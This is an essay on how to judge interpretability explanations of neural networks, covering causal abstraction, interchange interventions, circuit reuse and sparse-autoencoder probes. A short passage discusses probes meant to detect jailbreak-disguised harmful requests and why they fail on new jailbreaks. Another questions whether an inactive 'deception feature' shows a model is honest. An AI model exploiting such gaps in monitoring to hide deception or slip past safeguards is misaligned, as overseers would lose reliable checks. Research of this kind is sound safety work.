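*On structural accounts of model-explanations* discusses a related problem for the philosopher Alisa Bokulich, who thinks models with fictional elements can explain. Her example is a quantum particle in a stadium-shaped enclosure. Its wave function tends to concentrate along the paths that a classical ball could repeat forever. The particle does not follow these paths, but changing the enclosure's shape alters the paths and the wave pattern together, so physicists can use the paths to answer what-if questions. Bokulich counts this as a structural explanation.

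Gordon Belot and Lina Jansson objected that Ptolemy's astronomy seems to pass the same test. Ptolemy's planets move on small circles whose centres travel round larger ones, and anyone can work out how a planet's apparent backward motion would change if the circles were different. Counting these answers doesn't help to exclude his model, because the circles can be varied continuously and so give infinitely many answers. It works better to compare his model with Newton's, which covers everything Ptolemy's does and also how the orbits would change if the sun had a different mass. But the same comparison favours the Schrödinger equation over Bokulich's classical paths, so it excludes her example too. Applied to a neural network, it would presumably favour the full list of weights over any set of features.

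Clifton's "not explicit" condition doesn't exclude Ptolemy either. Ptolemy's model contains no list of backward motions, and an astronomer has to derive them from the circles. Choosing the circles to fit the motions doesn't set Ptolemy's astronomers apart, because Newtonians also estimate the masses of planets from what they observe. More importantly, Clifton's condition restricts what goes into the model but not the correspondence between model and world, which Newman's trick exploits.

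### Testing a match by intervention

Interpretability researchers have a method that makes the correspondence explicit and tests it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*.

On (1, 2, 3), this algorithm gives *S* = 3 and outputs 6. On (4, 5, 6), it gives *S* = 9. Inserting this 9 into the run on (1, 2, 3) changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. To test the network, a researcher picks the place where she thinks it stores *S*, records the activations there during a run on (4, 5, 6), and inserts them into a run on (1, 2, 3). Researchers call this kind of patching an interchange intervention. The network should now output 12. If the chosen activations made no difference, it would still output 6, and if they encoded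 the whole total, it would output 15.

This one success doesn't show which pair the network adds first, because the two inputs happen to differ by three in every position. If the network added *b* and *c* first, the inserted sum would be 11 and the output 1 + 11, which is also 12. If it added *a* and *c* first, the output would be 10 + 2, again 12. With (4, 6, 9) as the second input, the predicted outputs differ. They are 13 if the network adds *a* and *b* first, 16 if it adds *b* and *c* first, and 15 if it adds *a* and *c* first.

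Geiger and colleagues therefore require agreement for every pair of inputs, or a million pairs for the digits 0 to 9. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the idea to GPT-2 Small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It defines a competing algorithm for each pair of numbers the model might add first, and uses the task to show how a hypothesis can be only partly faithful to a network.

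The general theory is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use one function, τ, to translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, to translate interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(network after *i*) = algorithm after ω(*i*).

When a network matches an algorithm perfectly, intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same result as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm with it. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

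Often no single neuron carries a variable like *S*. Suppose two neurons have the activations *p* + *q* and *p* − *q*. When *p* = 1 and *q* = 2, the activations are 3 and −1. To change *p* to 5 and leave *q* alone, a researcher converts the activations into *p* and *q*, replaces the 1 with a 5, and converts back, which gives 7 and 3. In a real network nobody knows the right conversion in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search trains an invertible map to make as many interchange interventions as possible succeed. What a success shows depends heavily on which maps the search may use.

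### When the map can be anything

With no limit on the map, success is guaranteed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. Different inputs have to produce different activations in every layer. Each layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. (The set of possible inputs must also be countable, as it is for text and digital images.)

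Roughly, this is possible because a complicated enough map can supply the algorithm's results itself. Suppose a network has memorised the total for every combination of three digits and never computes *a* + *b*. Each input has its own activations, so one can build a map that assigns them whatever value *S* has in the algorithm for that input. When a researcher sets *S* to 9 and leaves *c* at 3, the map converts this combination into activations that lead to the output 12, and the conditions guarantee that such activations exist. Every interchange intervention therefore succeeds. Like Newman's made-up relation, which needed only enough things, this map needs only enough distinct activations. Interventions were supposed to exclude made-up matches, but they don't here because the map also determines which change to the network counts as "setting *S* to 9".

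A map that exists in principle might be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to detect when the items were equal in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, this algorithm matched the network much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seems to show where the network stores its intermediate results. But that difference disappeared with more flexible, non-linear maps, which gave a nearly perfect match in every layer. The most flexible maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights. However, an algorithm that merely copies the first item stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were still too small.

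Sutter and colleagues got more striking results with language models, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The two smallest models matched less well after training than before. In the largest model, which began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect accuracy at every stage from random starting weights onwards.

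The theorem does not cover these untrained networks, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The correct answers cannot come from these networks, so the ability that seems to be in them must come from the trained map.

### Control without explanation

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem when they argued that if a physical system runs a program whenever its states correspond to the program's states, then almost anything runs almost any program. The usual reply was that the causal relations must correspond as well. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, regard the new theorem as a stronger argument that this reply does not answer.

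They themselves accept that the network implements all these algorithms, but deny that every implementation explains much. Consider a circuit for the four-item task that checks whether the first pair is equal, separately computes the final answer from all four items in one step, and never checks the second pair. Someone can still work out whether the second pair is equal, because it is equal exactly when the first check agrees with the final answer. The circuit therefore counts as implementing the algorithm that checks both pairs. But changing only the algorithm's first check requires changing the circuit's first check and also rewiring how it computes the answer, and few people would say that such a circuit works by comparing two checks.

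Such a map gives whoever has it complete control over the outputs in the algorithm's terms, so Woodward's what-if questions alone don't exclude it. Geiger and colleagues think its fault shows when we want to predict what a system will do in unexamined cases, as we nearly always do. Healey's view of what explanations are for supports this, because a map that someone can build only if she already knows the network's response to every input gives her no new expectations. The reply that features help researchers form reliable expectations is therefore less vulnerable to trivial matches than a purely structural account is, but it still needs a way to tell in advance which matches will be reliable in new cases.

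### Many explanations of one small network

Trouble can also arise without elaborate maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for every explanation of networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute XOR in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and accept either.

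They first looked for circuits by running each possible part of the network with everything else removed, and found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, accepting any interpretation consistent with the activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

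As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

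These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit that works with the rest of the network removed is sufficient for the behaviour, but the intact network may not rely on it. One valid circuit can also contain another, and Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network might run it in both. XOR has only four basic cases, which limits what the tests can check. Still, the two candidate algorithms have different intermediate steps, and both passed an intervention test perfectly without needing a complicated map. Choosing the simplest explanation would not resolve the disagreement either, because Méloux and colleagues question whether we should dismiss an entirely different account for using one more node.

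They leave open whether this matters. If the goal is only to predict and control a network, several explanations can be acceptable, much as physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics. Finding out which steps the network takes requires stricter tests.

### Limiting the maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This assumes that networks represent variables along directions in activation space, which is somewhat plausible because later layers can easily read information stored that way. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences sometimes store a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length, and no linear map can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps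 rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope. Yet Sutter and colleagues could not justify the linear assumption formally, and even linear maps sometimes did better than the model itself.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine testing whether the gender of an English sentence's subject controls whether the verb is singular or plural, which it doesn't. They give a language model an extra neuron that records gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. The model already has a direction that controls the verb, with negative values producing "is" and positive values producing "are".

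The false match arises when the map picks out a direction that mixes the gender and verb values. For example, "The man next to the counter" could have a gender value of −2 and a verb value of −1, written (−2, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" could have (2, −1). The model follows both with "is". If the map picks out the diagonal direction, (0.707, 0.707), the two sentences differ by about 2.83 along it. Moving the first sentence to the second one's position on the diagonal therefore adds 2 to each value and gives (0, 1). The verb changes to "are", and gender appears to control it. The sentences differ only in the useless gender neuron, but the move also changed the verb value, which caused the switch to "are".

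In this example, the model's ordinary behaviour reveals the false match, because without an intervention the model produces "is" after "woman" too. A false match would be harder to notice if the model already gave the outputs the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search found such "parasite features" in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, when it used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

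The risk is greatest when someone trains the map to make the interventions succeed. Anthropic's researchers fixed their features before the Dallas experiment, so they had far less opportunity to manufacture a match, though they could still adjust the strength of a swap. Fixing the features in advance also restricts the map, and it assumes that the features from one kind of training are the right things to swap.

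### Untrained networks and unseen inputs

A comparison with untrained networks requires fewer assumptions about representation, only that a network with random weights has not learned the algorithm. That is hard to dispute if the network can't do the task. This check would have exposed the eight-layer maps, as it exposed the weakness of label scores for autoencoders. But it can only show that a method finds matches too easily. It does not help researchers choose between two algorithms that both match the trained network and do not match the random one, so it would leave much of the XOR problem unsolved.

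Testing a map on unseen inputs is more demanding if they differ enough from its training data. The maps for untrained language models succeeded on test sentences outside their training data, but failed when those sentences also used new names. Geiger and colleagues describe more encouraging work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in a model and could then better predict its behavior on variations of a task. For example, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two others might be given the prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

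Whoever decides that the currency is irrelevant and the comparison of numbers is what matters is making an assumption about which inputs the network treats alike. If a map fails on new names, the original match may have been spurious, or the network may handle those names differently. Even so, success on such inputs is harder to dismiss than success on more inputs like the training cases, because we would have no reason to expect a map that had only memorised those cases to work on the new ones.

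### Stating what would single out one explanation

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. Researchers have begun to ask for something similar in interpretability. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the map between a given network and a given algorithm is not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. One can redescribe the network's activations with any invertible map, and the agreement will still hold.

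A stricter definition assigns each variable in the algorithm its own block of the network's variables, with no overlap. This is an assumption about how the network represents things, and a strong one if features share neurons. The definition also does not guarantee a single answer, since the 159 placements in the XOR network already used separate groups of neurons. Researchers would have to add further conditions, for instance about which inputs matter or how the network learned.

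Newman's argument suggests that some such addition is needed, because structure alone cannot separate real relations from made-up ones. Interpretability researchers are better placed than Russell was because they can examine both sides of the correspondence. For example, they can check whether a neuron has outgoing connections, and the neuron that recorded gender had none.

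## Whether reuse shows how far an explanation extends

When the same features or circuits appear in explanations of many behaviours, the explanations may be good and extend to further cases, because a match made up to fit one behaviour should be of little use for explaining another. But these features or circuits may also appear so often only because they are flexible enough to fit almost anything.

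Regular waves are an extreme case because they make up every wave function. We learn nothing from finding them in a particular one until we know which waves it contains and how much of each. Kitcher requires patterns to be stringent, which excludes unification this easy to achieve.

The three views of quantum theory suggest different attitudes to reuse. A structuralist will tend to count reuse as a success because it shows that different phenomena share a structure. Someone with Bell's outlook will first ask whether the same thing recurs each time or only the same word. On Healey's view, physicists can use one matrix for both half-silvered mirrors and superconducting circuits only because they can describe the conditions that justify applying it to each. All three have reason to ask whether an attempt to reuse the elements could have failed.

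### Predicting reuse and finding it afterwards

An attempt at reuse can clearly fail if researchers say beforehand which elements they expect to find. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) provides a small example. Merullo and colleagues had found attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) in the language model GPT2-Medium that copy a word from the prompt to the output. Other researchers had proposed that when a model completes "The capital of France is", some heads extract the capital from the token for the country. Merullo and colleagues reasoned that the copying heads might do this too, even though "Paris" is not in the prompt. They then found seven heads for the task, four of which were copying heads they knew from earlier tasks.

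Reuse is much easier to find by relabelling. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for autoencoder features that could sort texts into categories. One feature was active on strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation, but it also helped pick out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency. Given one headline from that period and one from another, it ranked them correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone could relabel it "numbers and Obama-era headlines" and claim that one feature explains two things. But the researchers had selected it as the best of 128 candidates for those headlines, and they consider the connection spurious.

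Relabelling is sometimes justified. Another feature had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors", yet it identified places in Italy almost perfectly. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the label was wrong and that the feature responds to Italian things. The new label becomes a prediction once someone tests it, without changing it, on other texts.

### One circuit for two tasks

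Merullo and colleagues' main experiment compares two tasks that look quite different. In the first, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, and the model has to complete "Robert gave a ring to" with the other name. In the second, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil.

They found the circuits using path patching, which isolates the effect of one component on another along a chosen route. In the task with names, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. "Inhibition" heads pass on a signal that steers the mover heads, which do the copying, away from that name, so the mover heads copy "Matthew" instead. In the task with colours, the same detecting heads detect that "pencil" is repeated. A different group of heads passes on which object the question is about, and the mover heads copy a colour.

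The two circuits contained 32 different heads, and 25 of them (78%) were in both. The colour task's circuit lacked three inhibition heads and a "negative mover", which makes whatever word it attends to less likely, and used three other heads instead.

GPT2-Medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its answer was always one of the three colours in the question, but often a wrong one. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Using the circuit for names as a guide, the researchers forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7% without any new mistakes. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5%, and changing the negative mover alone raised it to 78.1%.

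The researchers had to know the right answer to choose which colours the heads should avoid, so this improvement is less remarkable than it sounds. The effect on the mover heads, which nobody had changed directly, is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as the researchers had expected from the circuit for names.

Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because its strategy already looked similar, so 78% is not a typical figure. They expected little overlap with a task about which years could end a war that began in 1732, and found that only three of the 18 components in that task's circuit were also in the circuit for names. The overlap between names and colours also shrank in larger versions of the same model. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT2-Large and none in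 GPT2-XL. Many heads in GPT2-XL still did the same kind of job on both tasks, but this supports the weaker claim that the network uses copying heads for both, rather than that it reuses the same head.

### Parts that every task needs

Two circuits may also overlap because some parts of a network are needed for almost everything it does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with roughly two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the most influence on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half the examples.

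Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks were consistent across examples. In a typical case, 88.6% of the components selected for one example belonged to the task's circuit. But removing that circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When the components were individual neurons, only 3.9% of those selected for one example belonged to the task's circuit, but removing that circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's. Autoencoder features in one of the models, Gemma 2 2B, gave results similar to those for neurons.

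Li and Subramani object that earlier studies, including that of Merullo and colleagues, did not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task requires. The objection has some force, but 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks in the one model Li and Subramani examined closely were MLP blocks, whereas Merullo and colleagues compared attention heads. Their task about years also shows that not every pair of tasks shares those heads. The mover heads' response to the repair is better evidence of a shared algorithm than percentage overlap is.

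The measured overlap between circuits also depends heavily on the method used to find them. Li and Subramani scored influence in two ways. On a scale from 0 to 1, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

A head that two tasks share may still behave differently in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that on average 73% of the heads that represent a task are the same whether the prompt gives instructions or examples, and that these shared heads produce the same output in both cases. It also notes that a head reused by unrelated tasks often produces a distinct output for each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) separates the facts a shared head responds to from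 the effect of its output on later components, because either could change with the task.

A more direct way to test whether reuse matters is to predict a network's successes and failures from it. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) attempted this with 13 models of up to 32 billion parameters in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. The models' median accuracy was 87.4% on sums written in digits, but only 36.4% on the same sums written in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

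For each model, the researchers identified the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to its answers on sums in digits. They measured how much these units contributed when the model attempted a sum in words. Models whose circuits for digits and English words overlapped more were better at sums in English (a correlation of 0.75). The correlation was weaker for Spanish and not statistically significant for Italian. Nearly every model relied more on the digit circuit for the English sums it got right than for those it got wrong. Components needed for every task would presumably contribute to right and wrong answers alike, so they do not easily explain this difference.

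A model that barely uses the digit circuit on a sum in words almost always gets it wrong, but a model that does use it may still fail for other reasons. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted whether it would answer correctly about as well as circuit use did in English, and clearly better in the other two languages, though circuit use added information that uncertainty did not.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, found a similar relationship in image classifiers. ("OOD", or "out of distribution", means unlike the training data.) They compared 48 trained networks on photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings. Networks that used similar circuits for a category across these styles, and different circuits for different categories, tended to be more accurate on an unfamiliar style, with a rank correlation of 0.88.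 They proved that a perfectly accurate network must have such circuits, but their evidence that imperfect networks are more accurate when they come closer to this pattern is experimental.

These results support treating reuse as evidence about a network's behaviour in new cases, at least for the tasks tested, but they do not justify assuming that reuse will occur. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews several of the language-model studies and concludes that one should presume neither reuse nor its failure in a new setting.

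### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

An explanation that uses a simplified model can fail in new cases even if the network handles them correctly. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers trained to match brackets. In a string such as "([{}])", each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The training strings used twenty types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

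The trained network finds the right opening bracket mainly through the attention in its second layer. The researchers simplified the vectors that determine this attention by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most. When they kept four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated how well the original handles them.

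A different simplification led to the opposite error. The original network spreads its attention over several positions, though most of it usually goes to one. The simplified version attended only to the highest-scoring position. This worked well on one kind of unfamiliar data, new arrangements, but not on another, strings nested more than ten deep. On those strings, the simplified network was slightly more accurate than the original, so it overstated the original's accuracy.

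Friedman and colleagues also found a gap in a more realistic task, predicting the next character in Java programs. They trained networks on this task and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the next characters repeated a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. But they found no noticeable gap for Java programs with deeper nesting, possibly because programs contain other clues to the right bracket. The networks were small, and large ones may not behave the same way.

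### Features compared with simple probes

Many researchers hoped that classifiers built from autoencoder features would do better on unfamiliar data than methods without features. They reasoned that a classifier using only a few meaningful features would be less likely to fit coincidental patterns in its training data. The usual comparison is with a linear probe that uses all the activations directly.

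Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison on 113 datasets, mainly with the model Gemma 2 9B. To imitate a researcher who can choose among tools, they tested whether adding feature-based probes to a set of standard methods improved the final choice. It did not consistently help, even when examples were few or categories were unbalanced. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, the feature-based probes often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

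A label can overstate how widely a feature applies. For example, a feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on the ranking measure used for the Obama headlines. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. They then tested the phrase in 15 other languages, and the feature was less active in all of them and completely inactive in French. The label "living room" was therefore wrong, although the feature still works as before in English.

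Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind obtained similar results in 2025 on a more practical problem: detecting harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised by "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested the probes on others. They also tested them on harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

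A linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. No single feature could fit the training examples, but about twenty together could. Those features also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have missed a concept that the model has, or that the model may have no basic concept of harmful intent and the linear probe may be combining many other concepts. They decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but keep them as a tool. The features had, for example, helped them notice and correct a formatting difference between harmful and harmless requests in their training data. Kantamneni and colleagues also found features useful for spotting faulty data, but could get similar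 results with simpler methods. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a pattern in their project, where early advantages for autoencoders vanished once the researchers found a strong alternative.

Later work has produced some positive results. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that features in image models did better than the original activations on unfamiliar data. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) used features to limit how much fine-tuning could change a model that connects images with text, and achieved the highest average accuracy across several changes in image type.

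Other work has tried to find the cause of the failures. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from known features and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies new combinations of familiar concepts, such as concepts 1 and 3 together when the training data contain 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 but never 1 with 3. In a simple example of this kind, an autoencoder failed on the missing combination even when its training included the right answers, while an older method, sparse coding, succeeded. Sparse coding runs a new search for each input to find a combination of a few directions, whereas an autoencoder applies one fixed calculation to every input. Linear probes can also fail on such combinations when there are more concepts than dimensions. If this diagnosis is right, the problem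 may lie in how autoencoders calculate the strength of each feature rather than in the idea of describing activations with a few elements.

### Three ways reach can be unclear

The simplest reason for not knowing a model's reach is that nobody has tested it on certain inputs. There was no evidence either way about French until someone translated the living-room sentences. Researchers can deal with this by testing more widely, and some now do so routinely. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a set of tools for finding and evaluating circuits, tests whether a circuit found on one task works on a related task without a new search.

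Such tests matter because scores on familiar data can be misleading. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found cases in which the usual measure of faithfulness ranked one circuit above another that did better on new data, even though the same search had produced both. In one set of these cases, the circuits ranked higher performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse.

More testing helps less if nobody can say when a model applies. Researchers who find a circuit "for addition" often rely on an informal sense of what counts as addition, much as physicists rely on an informal sense of where to place Bell's shifty split. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show how this can go wrong. They measured faithfulness by how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains when only the circuit is working normally,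 where 1 means all of it and 0 means none.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. The circuit for boxes scored only 0.12 on addition. Researchers then mixed the two tasks in one dataset and searched for a single circuit. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, slightly better than the 0.60 of the circuit found for boxes alone. But 98% of the new circuit's connections were in one or both of the old circuits, and most of these were not shared by the two. The search had pooled two mechanisms, which can't be distinguished from successful reuse by the score alone.

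The same thing could happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. Each variant's circuit worked on the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in seven, neither did. They propose grouping examples by which components matter for them, then looking for a separate circuit in each group. The groups are hypotheses about where each mechanism applies, but researchers don't have to guess the boundaries from the name of the task.

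A few results give explicit conditions. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves that if the true rule and the learned rule each depend on only a few features, the learned rule will carry over to new data that resemble the old in those features, however much they differ in others. Applying this theorem requires knowing which features the rules depend on, and for a language model that is usually the question at issue. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that certain parts of a circuit would remain after a limited number of changes to the examples used to find it, but the circuit could still fail on very different inputs. De Varda and colleagues say they do not know under which conditions their link between circuits and accuracy should hold.

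Reach can also be unclear because a model is known to leave something out. Circuit tracing uses error terms to record what its features miss, and these terms can be large. Even a small omission can matter. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, where the first is always 10 or −10 and the second is always 0.1 or −0.1, and the network's answer depends only on the sign of the second. If the two signs agree in all the familiar data, a simplified model that keeps only the first number retains 99.99% of the variation and predicts every answer in that data. On a new input with the activation (10, −0.1), the simplified model gets the answer wrong.

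Something like this may have happened in the bracket experiment, where Friedman and colleagues suggest that the directions they discarded varied little but mattered for new arrangements. Smith and colleagues tested a residue directly. They trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and it did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks than a probe trained on the activations themselves, so the part the autoencoder left out contained information about harmful intent.

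An explanation that fails outside the range where it has passed its tests can still be sound within that range, as Hooke's law is. But an engineer knows that stretching a spring further will eventually take it past the law's limit. A prompt can change in language, length, subject or wording, and there is usually no single scale for measuring how far it is from the tested cases. The box task is an exception, because distance can be measured by an object's position in a list. When Rai and colleagues took the circuit that Qwen2.5 7B used for the first object and applied it to later ones, its faithfulness declined with distance, from 0.93 for the first object to 0.27 for the eighth.

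Physicists don't know how far quantum theory extends either, but they don't withdraw the explanation of the C60 bands for that reason. The difference is that they have so far extended quantum theory to a great many new systems without finding one that contradicts it, whereas explanations of neural networks have failed after a change as small as translating a sentence into French.

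## How to judge an interpretability explanation when its features are undefined

An explanation of a model's behavior may be good in English even if it fails in French, so we have to decide how much to require of an explanation before we can judge it. Bell, Clifton and Healey all had standards for explanations in physics, and each standard suggests a test for interpretability explanations, such as the explanation of how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin".

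A Bell-like test requires every element to be defined precisely enough that two people applying the definition to the same network and prompt would always agree on whether the element is present. A structural test requires someone to derive the behaviour from a model of the network. The model must not simply list the behaviour, and the procedure used to match the model to the network must be capable of failing, which rules out the most flexible maps between them. A Healey-like test requires researchers to describe the behaviour without mentioning features, say when their model applies, use it to form correct expectations, and identify what the behaviour depends on.

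### Applying the tests to the Dallas explanation

Single features do well on the Bell-like test because the transcoder defines each one exactly. But the explanation is about "Texas", a group of features that people put together by hand. Another team might have left out the feature for law and government in Texas. The researchers could remove the ambiguity by defining "Texas" as a specific list of numbered features. This would technically satisfy the test, but they would still have to use their discretion to choose the list, much as physicists can move Bell's split without getting rid of it. The list also wouldn't show that its features represent Texas.

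The local replacement model's answer of "Austin" doesn't count toward the structural test, since its error terms guarantee that answer. The arrows count for more because nobody set by hand how strongly the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, or how strongly those promote "Austin". However, the graph covers a single prompt and contains no California features, so the researchers could not have calculated "Sacramento" from it. They expected that answer because of their verbal summary, that the model finds the state and then its capital. The successful swaps therefore support the summary more directly than they support the graph.

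The explanation passes most of the Healey-like test. One can describe the prompt and the answer without mentioning features, and the explanation starts from the prompt, as Jansson's criterion requires. Swapping the state features produced the expected answers, which shows that the answer can depend on those features.

The weak point is the rule for when the model applies, since Lindsey and colleagues could find out which prompts their graphs explained only by trying them. A possible rule could use the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt rather than to error terms. A researcher can calculate this share before interpreting the graph, so it could work a little like decoherence in Healey's account, but she would still have to decide how large a share is enough. The rule would also miss failures caused by frozen attention, because the graph does not count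 them as errors.

| Test | What the researchers showed | What they did not show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-like | How active each numbered feature is on the prompt | Why to use this dictionary, which features belong to "Texas", and what makes them about Texas | Single features pass; groups fail |
| Structural | How contributions from "Dallas" and "Texas" add up to favour "Austin" in the local replacement model | A derivation that covers other prompts, or that follows every step in the original network | Partial pass |
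| Healey-like | That swapping the state features changes the answer as expected | When the explanation applies, and how much the ordinary answer relies on the shortcut | Pass for this prompt; undecided for others |

The verdicts differ most over the "Texas" group, but for many purposes the disagreement makes no practical difference. Suppose a model places Dallas in Oklahoma and an engineer wants to correct the error. She can change the state features, run the prompt again and see whether the answer improves. If she is unsure whether a feature belongs to the group, she can try the change with and without it.

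The lack of a precise definition of a feature matters more when someone claims that a network does *not* contain something. "No deception feature was active" depends on which dictionary the researchers used, which of its features they counted as being about deception, and what the error terms contained. Two teams with different dictionaries could disagree, with no precise definition to settle who was right, so the Bell-like critic would not rely on the claim. The Healey-like critic would also reject it, because nobody has said when inactive known features are a good reason to expect honesty. The Bell-like critic would probably then look for a better definition of a feature, while the Healey-like critic would test how often deception occurs when no known feature for it is active.

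### Matching the network's own steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation in mechanistic interpretability must concern the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make falsifiable predictions. They compare features to subatomic particles, since both are unseen things that researchers have to posit and then discover.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. The local replacement model is behaviourally faithful on its prompt by construction, but how explanatorily faithful it is remains an open question.

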